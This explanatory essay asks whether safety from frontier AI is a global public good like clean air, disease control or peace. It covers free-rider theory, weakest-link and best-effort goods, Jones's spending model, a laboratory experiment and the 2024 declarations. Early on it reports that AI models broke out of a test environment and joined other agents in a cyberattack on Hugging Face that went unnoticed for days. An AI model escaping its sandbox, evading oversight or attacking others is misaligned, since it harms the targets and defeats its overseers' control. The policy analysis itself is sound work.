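# AI risk compared with clean air, disease control and peace between states

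## What a public good is, and how AI came to be compared with one

In economics, a public good is something that many people can enjoy at once without using it up, and that nobody can stop others from enjoying. Clean air, freedom from epidemics and the absence of war between states are familiar examples. They benefit even people who did nothing to secure them, and governments have created laws, treaties and permanent institutions to deal with all three. Since 2024, scientists, diplomats and policy researchers have been asking whether safety from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is also a public good, and whether these earlier measures can serve as models for protecting it. The two questions are separate, because safety from AI might be a public good in the strict sense and still require quite different institutions from those that deal with smoke or influenza.

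The concern is about *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, which a few companies in a few countries build. Some harms would come from accidents, in which a system does damage that nobody intended, or from loss of control, in which its developers cannot stop it. In July 2026 models from the American company OpenAI broke out of their environment during an exercise and joined a large collective of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) in a cyberattack on the technology firm Hugging Face. Nobody noticed for days, until Hugging Face raised the alarm, as Common Dreams reported in *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* (2026). OpenAI's rival Anthropic has also announced break-outs from test environments, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). Other harms would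 come from people misusing AI to do harm; Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, names cyberattacks and bioterrorism. AI could also damage systems that society depends on, such as infrastructure, the economy or the arrangements that keep a military crisis from becoming a war. Greminger (2026), in a speech on the risks of AI, spoke of military escalation and even unintentional nuclear war.

### Rivalry, excludability and externality

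Economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether anyone can shut others out. Kaul (2000), in *Global Public Goods*, illustrates this with a piece of cake and a street sign. Cake is *rival* because once somebody has eaten it, others cannot enjoy it, and *excludable* because its owner can refuse to hand it over. A street sign is *non-rival* because it does not wear out however many people look at it, and *non-excludable* because there is no practical way to hide it from those who never paid for it. A public good is both non-rival and non-excludable.

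A good can have both properties, either one alone, or neither, which gives four kinds. The international examples in the table come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025).

| | Rival | Non-rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Excludable** | Private good: a cross-border oil reserve | Club good: a satellite network |
| **Non-excludable** | Common good: ocean fish stocks | Public good: a stable climate |

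Adding a country to a satellite network takes little away from the other subscribers, but the operator can cut off a country that stops paying. Any fleet can catch ocean fish, but each fish it lands is gone for everyone else. (Fish are a "common good" in a technical sense, unrelated to the phrase's use in political speeches.) The oil example is less clear-cut than the others, because if two states can both drill into one field, neither can exclude the other, and the field is then more like the fish. No country can be excluded from a stable climate, and one country's benefit from it doesn't reduce another's. According to the same paper, this is also true of the eradication of a disease and a low risk of world-scale war. These are *global public goods* because their benefits reach people in all or most countries.

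An *externality* is a cost or benefit of an action that falls on people other than the one who acts. A factory's smoke, for example, is a cost to the neighbours that does not appear in the factory's accounts. Most of the benefit of any contribution to a public good is external to the contributor. In *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, Kaul, Conceição and colleagues call air pollution, financial contagion and war public "bads", whose costs spread as indiscriminately as the benefits of a stable climate. Blomquist and colleagues also describe AI safety in terms of externalities, as protecting against the negative externalities of AI systems while preserving their benefits.

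Kaul and colleagues argue that in most cases societies make goods public or private, and have often moved them from one category to the other. Sunlight is an exception, because it would be nearly impossible to stop a person from enjoying it. They give the example of knowledge about the medicinal effects of plants. Some communities had institutions that kept this knowledge open to all, but the worldwide spread of intellectual property rules has left less room for such choices. Much of what people want from AI can also be made public or private. A company can publish a method for testing its models or keep it secret, so whether the method is a public good depends on someone's decision.

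### Free riding

Public goods are hard to fund because whoever pays gets only part of the benefit. Suppose each of ten countries can spend $6 billion on a measure that gives every one of the ten, itself included, a benefit worth $2 billion. One country's spending then yields $20 billion in benefits, a net gain of $14 billion for the group. But the country that pays gets back only $2 billion, which leaves it $4 billion worse off than if it had done nothing.

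That loss of 4 does not depend on what the others do. If the other nine all spend, the tenth ends up with 14 if it joins in (20 in benefits less its own 6) and 18 if it holds back. If none of the others spends, it loses 4 by joining in and loses nothing by holding back. Holding back is better for it either way, and the same is true for the other nine, so all ten hold back and end up with 0, when each could have had 14 if all had spent.

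*Free riding* means enjoying a good that others provide without contributing to it. Strictly speaking, nobody in the example free rides, because nobody has produced a good to enjoy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* distinguishes this case from one where some contribute and others free ride, but traces both to the same three conditions. First, each party's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute (18 of the 20 here). Second, a party is likely to give up more by contributing than it gets back from its own contribution (6 against 2). Third, one party's choice has little effect on what the others choose.

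Treaties address the last condition. Suppose some of the ten sign an agreement to pay only as long as all the other signatories pay. With three signatories, each spends 6 and gets 6 back, so they gain nothing. With four, each spends 6 and gets 8, a net gain of 2, while the six outsiders get 8 without paying. A signatory that left would gain 6 instead of 2 if the other three kept paying, and nothing if they stopped. So the agreement survives only if its members believe that a single defection would end it. The size of the group matters, as David Hume saw in 1739. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows that his own failure would end the project, but a thousand people will each look for a way to leave the burden to the rest.

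The size of a party's own stake also matters. If one country were so exposed that paying 6 brought it a benefit of 7, it would pay whatever the others did. The economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might supply some AI safety in this way, for instance by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests, but they add that powers deciding alone may also push each other to race.

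A contribution to a public good does not have to be money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes giving something up for a joint effort, as a volunteer for military service does, from holding back, as a factory does when it limits its pollution. Thomas Hobbes's example from 1651, civil peace, requires holding back. Everyone is safer if everyone refrains from attacking, and Hobbes thought that only a ruler with the power to punish could make refraining rational. An AI developer can contribute in either way, by paying for tests or by delaying a profitable system. In both cases the developer bears the cost, while much of the protection goes to people who will never be its customers, which is why Blomquist and colleagues expect markets to supply too little of it.

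### The good and the tools that supply it

The same good can often be described positively or negatively. Blomquist and colleagues pair access to clean air and a stable climate with freedom from climate disasters, access to international stability with freedom from war, and access to medical treatments and vaccines with freedom from pandemics. The choice of description matters little in the first two pairs but a lot in the third. A dose of vaccine is as rival and excludable as Kaul's piece of cake, and during the COVID-19 pandemic rich countries showed how thoroughly they could exclude others from vaccines. Freedom from a pandemic, by contrast, is a condition that nobody can ration once it exists.

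This is one reason to separate the *core good*, the condition people want, from the *tools* that help bring it about. The World Health Organization makes much the same distinction between "final" public goods, which are outcomes such as the eradication of polio, and "intermediate" ones, which contribute to those outcomes (definitions collected in Ress, 2013, *Global Public Goods, transnational public goods*). The tools for peace include peacekeeping forces and arms control treaties. Those for health include medical knowledge and early warning systems, and those for the climate include agreements to cut emissions.

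The tools used to produce a public good need not be public goods themselves. With AI, the core good would be safety, a state of affairs in which advanced systems do not cause the harms described above, and the tools would include tests, technical standards and treaties. A government may keep a testing method secret to preserve a lead over its rivals, but foreigners will still be safer if the method detects a dangerous system before release. Everyone may also have free access to a safety standard that no developer follows, in which case the standard is public but does not produce safety. Much argument about whether "AI safety" is a public good arises because people use the phrase both for the condition and for the research and rules that are supposed to produce it. The condition can be a public good even if a particular piece of research is not.

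### From the theory of taxation to AI

The theory of public goods began with taxes. In *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods*, Desmarais-Tremblay finds the first clear English statement of the free-rider argument in a 1939 footnote by the economist Richard Musgrave. Musgrave was attacking the theory that taxes are voluntary payments for public services. He pointed out that if many people share the cost, any one of them can pay less without noticeably affecting the supply, but if all of them do so, the services shrink. Earlier writers had known about free riders but set them aside as a "pathological group".

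Paul Samuelson gave the idea its mathematical form in a three-page paper in 1954. With an ordinary private good, the total is the sum of what individuals consume: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ. With what Samuelson called a collective consumption good, each person consumes the whole: X = x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ. One person's consumption then, in his words, "leads to no subtraction from any other individual's consumption of that good". So judging whether one more unit is worth its cost means adding up its value to everybody, which is the 20 in the ten-country case, whereas a buyer in a market considers only the 2. Samuelson's definition covers rivalry but not excludability. Musgrave was the first to define public goods by both criteria, in 1969, and the four-way table dates from a 1973 textbook he wrote with Peggy Musgrave. Olson's 1965 book had already extended the free-rider argument from public finance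 to collective action of every sort, so people studying alliances and treaties could use it too.

Later work extended the idea to the whole world. Kaul, Grunberg and Stern (1999), in *Global Public Goods*, a volume for the UN Development Programme, argued that much of what governments then called aid to poor countries had little to do with poverty. They described the ozone hole, climate change, HIV, drug trafficking and financial volatility as matters of "global housekeeping". Many readers found the idea useful, but some asked what the new label added, since diplomats had been calling the same problems "global challenges" for years. The same question applies to AI. The label is useful if it helps us predict what will happen, above all that parties who each want the good will fail to provide it, and if it helps us identify which parties will fail and why. Buchholz and Sandler (2021), in a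 survey of later research also titled *Global Public Goods*, therefore look beyond rivalry and excludability to how far the benefits spread and how separate contributions combine to determine the total supply.

Nautilus Institute's *What are global public goods?* quotes a looser definition from the International Task Force on Global Public Goods. The Task Force counted as global public goods those issues that matter to the international community, that countries acting alone cannot or will not deal with adequately, and that a broad consensus or a legitimate process has identified as such. Under this definition, safety from AI becomes a global public good partly because enough governments agree to treat it as one, whereas under the economists' definition it depends only on whether AI safety has the two properties.

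The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied this literature to existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In a 2002 paper, he wrote that reductions in existential risks in general are global public goods, that the market may therefore undersupply them, and that respect for national sovereignty is no excuse for failing to act against a major existential risk.

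Participants in an online discussion, *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*, disagreed about what kind of good is at stake. One compared protection against extinction with a lighthouse, because one ship's use of the light leaves no less for the next, and many who benefit do not know it. Another replied that what people use up is room for risky behaviour. If a society will tolerate only so much danger, the more one party takes, the less remains for the others, so that room is rival, as fish in a shared sea are. A third held that the resource is existence itself, which is neither rival nor excludable, while the money for protecting it is both. They can all be right, since they are classifying different things.

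A harder objection in the same discussion was that the incentives differ. Someone who spares an overgrazed pasture while the neighbours keep grazing loses by it, but someone who averts extinction gains enormously, even if nobody else helps. The answer was that one has to multiply that gain by the small chance that one party's effort makes the difference, and the expected gain is then again less than what that party spends. This seems right for a private citizen, but much less obviously so for a state that is home to several of the leading developers, which might be in the position of the country that spends 6 and gets back 7.

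Participants also noticed that people disagree about which of these risks are real, whereas a community that fines its polluters usually agrees that the smoke does harm. But people have disagreed about other harms too. One participant observed that while the dangers of smoking were still in dispute, smokers and tobacco company employees were considerably less likely than other people to believe in them.

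The comparison reached a wide public in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by scientists and other prominent people, including leaders of the AI industry. It called for the world to make preventing human extinction by AI a "global priority", alongside dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement compares how much is at stake. It does not use the term public good or address whether the methods that work against pandemics would work against AI. Other appeals soon went further. In 2024 The Elders, a group of former heads of government and senior officials, and the Future of Life Institute issued an open letter that listed AI with nuclear war and pandemics as dangers no country can tackle alone. The Hans India reported in *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN* that the signatories of a later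 call for binding limits on AI cited the treaties against biological weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals as evidence that enforceable global rules are achievable.

Several declarations in 2024 described AI safety, or knowledge about AI, as a global public good. In March 2025, Blomquist and colleagues published a paper on what that description would commit anyone to. Its sixteen authors came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research centre at the University of Oxford, and from partners that included the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in the United States and Concordia AI, a social enterprise with offices in Beijing and Singapore. Authors at Tsinghua University and Shanghai Jiao Tong University also took part. The paper states that authorship does not imply agreement with every point. It recommends no particular policy and ends with a list of research questions.

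Clean air, disease control and the absence of conflict between states gave people something definite to act together for. The paper's central question, on which this whole comparison rests, is whether AI has an equivalent good that is just as basic and as easy to name. The question was partly economic, concerning the two properties of a public good, and partly political, since talk of clean air and freedom from disease had helped to set off collective responses that more technical language might not have.

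In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü made a more direct argument. Robinson is a former president of Ireland and a former UN High Commissioner for Human Rights; Üzümcü used to head the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which polices the treaty banning them. In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026), they appeal to precedent, arguing that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. This argument holds only if AI risk resembles those earlier risks in whatever respects made them governable, regardless of whether safety from AI is non-rival or non-excludable.

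## How public goods are supplied, and which kind AI safety is

Asteroid defence and polio eradication are both non-rival and non-excludable, but they require different things of governments. One country with a good enough space programme could deflect an asteroid for everyone, whereas polio is gone only when every country has got rid of it. In *Why Cooperate?* (Barrett, 2007), the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods by what their supply depends on, because this determines who has to act and whether they have a reason to. He made the same point in a commentary for Resources for the Future, *Why we need to focus on global public goods*, where he attributes the world's success in eradicating smallpox, preventing nuclear war and protecting the ozone layer to incentives and to the ability of international institutions to change them.

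### Five types

AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good* (2016) sets out Barrett's five types of public good, with examples. A *best-effort* good depends on the single most successful contribution, whether one country makes it or several make it jointly. Examples are asteroid defence and stopping an outbreak of disease at its source. A *weakest-link* good, such as the eradication of a disease, depends on whoever does least. An *aggregate-effort* good depends on the total of what everyone does. Countries supply a *mutual-restraint* good by refraining from something, as when they forgo nuclear weapons. They supply a *coordination* good by all doing the same thing. Carnegie Council's *Why Cooperate?* (2007), a summary of a talk by Barrett, gives the coordination of international time as an example.

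Jonathan Anomaly's review of the book (Anomaly, 2009, also titled *Why Cooperate?*) uses two small countries to illustrate the difference between aggregate-effort and weakest-link goods. Monaco and Montenegro emit so little greenhouse gas that the world can slow climate change without them, but if either has polio, the world needs its cooperation to eradicate the disease. Weakest-link goods therefore give rich countries a selfish reason to help poor ones, since a collapsed state cannot run a vaccination campaign. But Anomaly points out that each rich country would prefer that another pay for this help, so the free-rider problem returns when they decide who will provide it.

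Best-effort goods look like the easiest of the five to supply, because nobody has to persuade anybody else. AI Impacts expects a country to supply such a good if doing so alone is within its means and in its interest. Anomaly is less sure, because if several countries could afford the asteroid defence, each country's leaders would prefer that another country bought it, and they may all wait.

### The sum, the minimum and the maximum

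Three of the five types have simple formulas, which the economist Jack Hirshleifer had published more than twenty years earlier. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good, X, is the sum of what the members of a group contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it may also be the smallest contribution or the largest:

- aggregate effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
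- weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- best effort: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Suppose three countries contribute 9, 7 and 2 units. The table shows how much of the good results, and how much would result if one country contributed one more unit.

| | Supply | One more from the country giving 9 | One more from the country giving 7 | One more from the country giving 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aggregate effort** | 18 | 19 | 19 | 19 |
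| **Weakest link** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Best effort** | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

With an aggregate-effort good, an extra unit adds the same amount whoever gives it, so it should come from the cheapest source. With a weakest-link good, only the country giving 2 units can increase the supply, and 12 of the 18 units the three countries have given are wasted. With a best-effort good, the extra unit should go to the leading country's effort, and the other two countries' contributions add nothing.

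The incentives differ too. In the previous section's ten-country example, a case of aggregate effort, each country did better by holding back, no matter what the others did. With a weakest link, if everyone else gives 5, a country that gives 4 reduces the supply to 4 for everyone, itself included. It therefore has no reason to give less than 5 as long as the fifth unit is worth its cost, and no reason to give 6. Hirshleifer works this out for two parties in a correction to his paper (1985). Each matches the other's contribution up to the most it is willing to give, and the best they can settle on is the lower of the two limits. If one would give up to 5 and the other up to 8, they settle at 5. That is still too little, because the efficient level lies between 5 and 8, and the keener party may find it worthwhile to pay part of the other's costs.

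Many goods fall between the pure types. Hirshleifer handles these by ranking the contributions from smallest to largest and giving each a weight. If all the weights are 1, the supply is the sum of the contributions. If the smallest contribution has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, the supply equals the smallest contribution. With weights of 1, ½ and ¼, contributions of 2, 7 and 9 supply 7.75 units. Every country's effort then adds to the supply, but a unit from the country doing least adds four times as much as a unit from the country doing most.

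### Adding up risks

An AI developer's contribution to safety is more like a probability than a number of units. Suppose five developers each run an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster. A safe year requires all five to avoid disaster, and the chance of that is 0.99⁵, or 95.1%. If one of them is careless and runs a 10% chance, the figure falls to 86.5%. Over ten years, the five careful developers have a 60.5% chance of avoiding disaster, compared with 23.3% for the group with one careless member.

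This resembles a weakest link, because the careful developers can do little to make up for the careless one. The chance of a safe year would rise from 86.5% to only 90% if all four careful developers eliminated the risk from their own work, but to 95.1% if the careless one became as careful as the others are now.

But AI safety only roughly resembles a weakest-link good. When risks are small, the chance of a disaster is close to the sum of the separate risks (here 14%, against a true figure of 13.5%), so a percentage point of risk matters about equally wherever it comes from. The careless developer matters most because it has more points to remove, and they are presumably easier to remove, since it has not yet taken the obvious precautions. The number of developers also matters, because their risks add up. Fifteen careful developers together have an 86% chance of a safe year, slightly worse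 than four careful ones and a careless one. If safety depended only on the weakest link, adding ten developers as careful as the rest would not increase the risk.

The risks might also not be independent. If all five developers built their systems by the same method and the method had a hidden flaw, the systems might all fail together or not at all. A shared flaw with a 1% chance of causing disaster would leave a 99% chance of a safe year. That is better than the independent case, but every developer would depend on the same piece of research.

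### Would one country pay for everybody?

In Olson's "privileged" group, at least one member gains enough from the good to pay for it alone. Whether the world is such a group for AI safety depends on how much that safety is worth to a single large country. The Stanford economist Charles Jones has tried to estimate this for the United States.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value that American agencies place on a life when they set safety rules, about $10 million. As Platypus Economics, a newsletter, explained in September 2026, such figures come from what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. Airbags in American cars cost about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2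 million per life, so they are well worth their cost by this measure. By the same measure, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to the average American, which is more than a year's output per person.

How much to spend then depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's model, the probability of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody does anything, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, N is the number of people, x is what each of them spends, and α measures how effective the spending is. Without spending the risk is δ₀, and no amount of money can bring it below (1 − φ)δ₀. In his baseline case the risk is 1%, it comes due after ten years, half of it is removable, and a full year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which cuts the risk from 1% to 0.67%.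 For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to COVID-19, which carried a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

Nobody knows the right values for these quantities, so Jones ran the model ten million times with values drawn from wide ranges. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%, mostly those where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. Jones told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now."

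These figures include only the lives of the people who pay, so they leave out foreigners and, in the main version, future generations. If they are roughly right, the United States is like the country that spends 6 and gets back more than 6. It should pay even if nobody else does, and the rest of the world would get the protection free.

But the conclusion depends heavily on φ, the removable share of the risk. When Jones lowers φ from 50% to 20%, optimal spending falls from 15.8% of GDP to 5.9%, and at 10% it is zero. An American government can do much more about American developers than about foreign ones. So a country that hosts most of the dangerous development may be willing to pay alone, while a country that hosts little of it may rationally spend nothing on its own, even if its citizens are very frightened.

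A country's population also matters, because the risk in the formula depends on total spending, Nx. In the baseline case, the first dollar the United States spends buys about three dollars' worth of safety. A country with a tenth of the population and the same income per head would value its citizens' lives just as highly, but the same percentage of its GDP would remove only about a tenth as much risk, so its first dollar would buy well under a dollar's worth. By using total spending, Jones treats AI safety as an aggregate-effort good, meaning that a dollar contributes the same wherever it is spent. If most of the risk came from one careless developer abroad, a large budget at home would achieve far less than the model implies.

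A government that accepted Jones's estimates would already be spending much more than any does. Governments may doubt that the risk is as high as 1%, or that the money would help, and a third of his runs would justify the second doubt. The companies building the systems have less reason to pay than the country as a whole. Jones notes that their actions have huge externalities, and he asks whether governments should tax the chips used for AI and spend the proceeds on safety research. After writing the paper, he went on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, according to Platypus Economics.

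### Sorting the parts of AI safety

Blomquist and colleagues assign different parts of AI safety to three of the five types. They treat shared standards for assessing safety as an aggregate effort, comparable to the rules on ozone-depleting chemicals, which needed both producing and consuming countries to take part. They treat basic safety capabilities and monitoring as a weakest link, needed wherever anyone develops or deploys AI, just as disease surveillance is needed wherever a disease might emerge. They treat research breakthroughs as a best-effort good. Their examples are robustness techniques, which keep a system reliable in unfamiliar or hostile conditions, and formal verification, which proves mathematically that a program behaves as specified. For these breakthroughs, they recommend concentrating resources on the key problems and making sure the solutions reach everyone.

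AI safety seems best classified as a weakest-link good, but preventing accidents is a smaller task than the comparison with disease suggests. Health workers have to reach every country to eradicate a disease, whereas accidents in building frontier AI can only happen where somebody is building it, and few companies are. Misuse can happen in more places, because a criminal can use an AI system in a country that could never have built it.

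Standards are harder to classify. Writing one is an aggregate effort to which many experts can add a little, and it would lose little if a few countries didn't take part. But following one can become a weakest-link problem. Blomquist and colleagues themselves warn of "regulatory flight", in which developers move their activities to places with less burdensome rules. If developers can do that easily, overall safety depends on the most permissive country that has the computers and staff to receive them, and adding another strict country changes little.

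Classifying AI safety as a best-effort good leaves a similar gap, because a discovery usually has to be used by the people who create the danger. In the earlier example of four careful developers and one careless one, a technique that cut any developer's risk to a tenth would raise the chance of a safe year from 86.5% to 98.6% if all five adopted it. The chance would rise to 89.6% if only the four careful developers adopted it, and to 95.1% if only the careless one did. Finding the technique is a matter of best effort, but most of the protection comes from its use by the careless developer, who is probably the least interested in it. Until that developer adopts the technique, it does not reduce the risk from that developer's system.

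One country can deflect an asteroid on everyone's behalf without the others having to do anything. Research on AI is fully a best-effort good only if whoever makes the discovery can apply it for everyone in the same way. A way of detecting and blocking attacks by other people's AI systems might qualify, at least in part, but a better method of training one's own system does not, because other developers have to choose to use it. A research budget may therefore do more good if it funds a slightly weaker technique that is cheap enough for a careless company to adopt, rather than a stronger one that only the most conscientious company would pay for.

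Blomquist and colleagues leave out mutual restraint and coordination, which include some of the measures people most often propose for AI. An agreement not to build a certain kind of system, or not to release one until it has passed certain tests, is mutual restraint. As with a weakest link, one defector can spoil the result for everyone. But a country that neglects polio saves only money and still has the disease, while a country that builds a weapon its rivals have agreed not to build gains an advantage over them. AI Impacts makes this point about nuclear non-proliferation, which is hard to supply because many countries have strong reasons to want their own deterrent despite the cost. To the extent that an AI developer profits from going ahead while others wait, withholding a dangerous system also depends on mutual restraint, and giving the laggard money or expertise, which works for weakest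 links, will not be enough.

Coordination is the easiest of the five once it has begun. Drivers would keep to the same side of the road as other drivers even without police. Some arrangements for AI might work in the same way. If most developers reported accidents in one format, or most governments accepted the results of one set of tests, a newcomer would save trouble by joining in. But a burdensome rule is more like a speed limit, because a driver gains by breaking it while others obey it. People call both kinds of rule "standards", but a burdensome safety standard requires restraint as well as coordination, so a government would be wrong to expect it to spread by itself as a file format does.

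### When nobody knows how much is enough

If the least careful party largely determines how safe AI is, it matters how groups of people behave in that situation. The economists Fredrik Carlsson, Claes Ek and Andreas Lange tested this in a laboratory experiment in Vienna, first reported in *All It Takes Is One* (2021) and later published as *One bad apple spoils the barrel*. They put 580 students in groups of ten and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or contribute. Each token contributed brought a small return to all ten members, but every member lost €15 unless the group reached a certain threshold.

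To reach the threshold, some groups of ten students had to contribute 150 tokens in total. In others the threshold was a weakest link, so every member had to contribute at least 15. In a further set of groups, the students knew only that the threshold was equally likely to be any whole number from 100 to 200 for the group's total, or from 10 to 20 for each member. Before deciding, students could announce what they intended to give and propose what the group should give, but these statements were not binding.

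When the students knew the threshold, nine out of ten weakest-link groups reached it, compared with six out of ten groups where the total counted. Uncertainty about the threshold reversed the order. The average chance of reaching it fell to 15% for the weakest-link groups and 50% where the total counted, though the drop from 60% to 50% could easily be due to luck. Even a narrow range of 14 to 16 tokens lowered the weakest-link groups' chance to 46%.

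Uncertainty about the threshold made no significant difference to the mean contribution under either rule, but it changed how a few students behaved. When the weakest-link students knew the threshold was 15, 99% of them gave at least that much, but when they didn't know it, 17% gave less than 15 and 5% gave nothing. One such student can make a group of ten fail, and in four out of ten groups somebody gave less than 10 tokens, which made failure certain. Where the total counted, more students gave little, but others who gave all 20 tokens could partly make up for them.

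Theory had suggested instead that if the total counts and the threshold is very uncertain, selfish players should give nothing, because each person's tokens hardly affect the odds. Under the weakest-link rule, cooperation should at least be possible, because everyone's contribution remains decisive. Carlsson, Ek and Lange modelled their experiment on an earlier one by Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, according to their registration (2019). In that earlier experiment, uncertainty did ruin cooperation where the total counted, with success falling from 80% to 7%. The results may differ partly because the students in Vienna mostly kept their promises, while those in a later study by Barrett and Dannenberg contributed only about half of what they had pledged. The finding about totals is therefore unsettled. The weakest-link finding rests on ten groups for each main condition, but the fall from 90%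 to 15% is too large to put down to chance.

Promises helped in every case, but they work much better when everyone knows what they are supposed to do. When the threshold was known, only 30% of the weakest-link groups reached it in a first round without communication, but 90% did once the students could talk. When the threshold was unknown, communication raised the average chance of reaching it only from 2% to 15%.

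AI developers are in some ways worse off than these students. The students knew the range of possible thresholds and that every number in it was equally likely, but nobody knows how much testing or how long a delay is enough to prevent an AI disaster. The developers also differ in wealth and in how serious they think the danger is, whereas the students all had 20 tokens and faced the same loss. But there are fewer than ten leading developers, and they make their choices repeatedly, so they have more chances to learn whom to trust.

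They might also be able to watch one another. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, reports an older experiment in which subjects contributed one after the other. As Hirshleifer's theory predicts, free riding was lowest for a weakest-link good and highest for a best-effort one. With a weakest-link good, someone who has seen the first player contribute 15 knows that matching it will not be wasted. The students in Vienna could rely only on what the others said. To have the assurance that comes from seeing others contribute, an AI developer would need some way of checking what precautions its competitors have taken.

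## Which goods are proposed as AI's counterpart to clean air

Between July and September 2024, four groups of scientists, officials and policy researchers described something about AI as a global public good. Some meant protection from dangerous systems, some meant knowledge or rules, and some meant AI itself. Blomquist and colleagues compared the four groups' documents, added suggestions from a workshop, and identified seven goods that could have the role in AI policy that clean air has in environmental policy.

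### Who proposed what in 2024

The narrowest proposal came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao took part in its September meeting in Venice. According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the participants spent three days discussing how to enforce the "red lines" drawn at an earlier meeting in Beijing. As Gardels lists them in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, these lines prohibit developers from building systems that can copy or improve themselves on their own, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

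Scientists declared in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) that the world must recognise AI safety as a global public good because AI's risks are global. They asked states to treat safety as an area for cooperation, separate from their competition over AI capabilities. They also made three proposals. National safety authorities would agree on emergency measures, such as registering models and reporting incidents. Developers of the most capable systems would have to present a "safety case", showing in detail that a system is safe, before releasing it. A wide range of governments and philanthropists would pay for independent research, including research on how states could check one another's claims. Gardels puts the eventual funding target at a third of AI research and development spending, whereas the archived text from IDAIS asks only for "a significant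 fraction".

The Venice scientists called safety a public good and proposed safety protocols as tools for achieving it. Blomquist and colleagues take them to mean that the protocols, along with methods of verification, are themselves the public good, which seems slightly off.

Later the same month, 21 researchers and policy experts signed the Manhattan Declaration during the UN General Assembly. Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a professor at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, sponsored it. Blomquist and colleagues identify its public good as scientific knowledge, and several of its ten points concern research, including international collaboration and open science. But *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (Institute for Advanced Study, 2024) uses the phrase "global public good" only once, in the heading of its third point,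 where it refers to AI and its uses in health and education. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"* also applied the phrase to AI.

The Shanghai report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, came out at the World AI Conference in July 2024. It is separate from the Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance, which, Concordia AI reported, the city's Party secretary announced at the same conference. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the government and academic institutions behind the report saw the capacity to govern AI as the public good, with safety as one part of it alongside reliability and fairness. If one country works out how to regulate AI well, others can learn from it without leaving the first worse off.

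The broadest of the four was *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Its seven recommendations include a scientific panel, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training people and a global fund. The advisory body used the phrase "global public good" for pooled scientific knowledge, but Blomquist and colleagues find the same idea behind its proposals for institutions and infrastructure. In a newspaper article about the report, its co-chair Artigas and her co-authors wrote that seizing AI's opportunities is as important as guarding against its harms.

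Several people were involved in more than one of these documents. Bengio took part in Venice and sponsored the Manhattan Declaration. Carme Artigas and James Manyika, the co-chairs of the UN body, also signed that declaration, and Nelson sat on the UN body. The phrase's appearance in four places within three months is therefore weak evidence that it fits. It is more telling that these people used it for such different things even though they knew one another well.

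### The seven candidates

Four of the seven candidate goods in Blomquist and colleagues correspond roughly to the four documents. Participants in a December 2024 workshop suggested the last three.

| Candidate | What people would have | What they would be free from |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe and controllable systems** | Safety protocols, tests, ways to verify claims | Uncontrolled AI, catastrophic failures |
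| **Shared scientific understanding** | Research facilities, cooperation between scientists | Isolated research, knowledge that only a few hold |
| **Governance capability** | Workable rules, coordinated policies | Gaps in regulation, failures to coordinate |
| **Infrastructure for developing AI** | Technical facilities, training, development tools | Digital divides |
| **Human agency** | Meaningful choice and control | Automated oppression, loss of autonomy |
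| **A common stock of safety knowledge** | Safety research, good practice, tools for assessing risk | Failures that shared knowledge would have prevented |
| **Beneficial AI systems** | Safe applications that serve the public interest | Harmful applications, systems with the wrong aims |

Blomquist and colleagues list features of non-rivalry and non-excludability for all seven, but some of these features are hopes rather than facts. For infrastructure, for example, they write that development resources are "openly accessible". A supporter may want this to be true, but it does not mean that nobody can be excluded. The two tests work better on specific goods than on broad categories.

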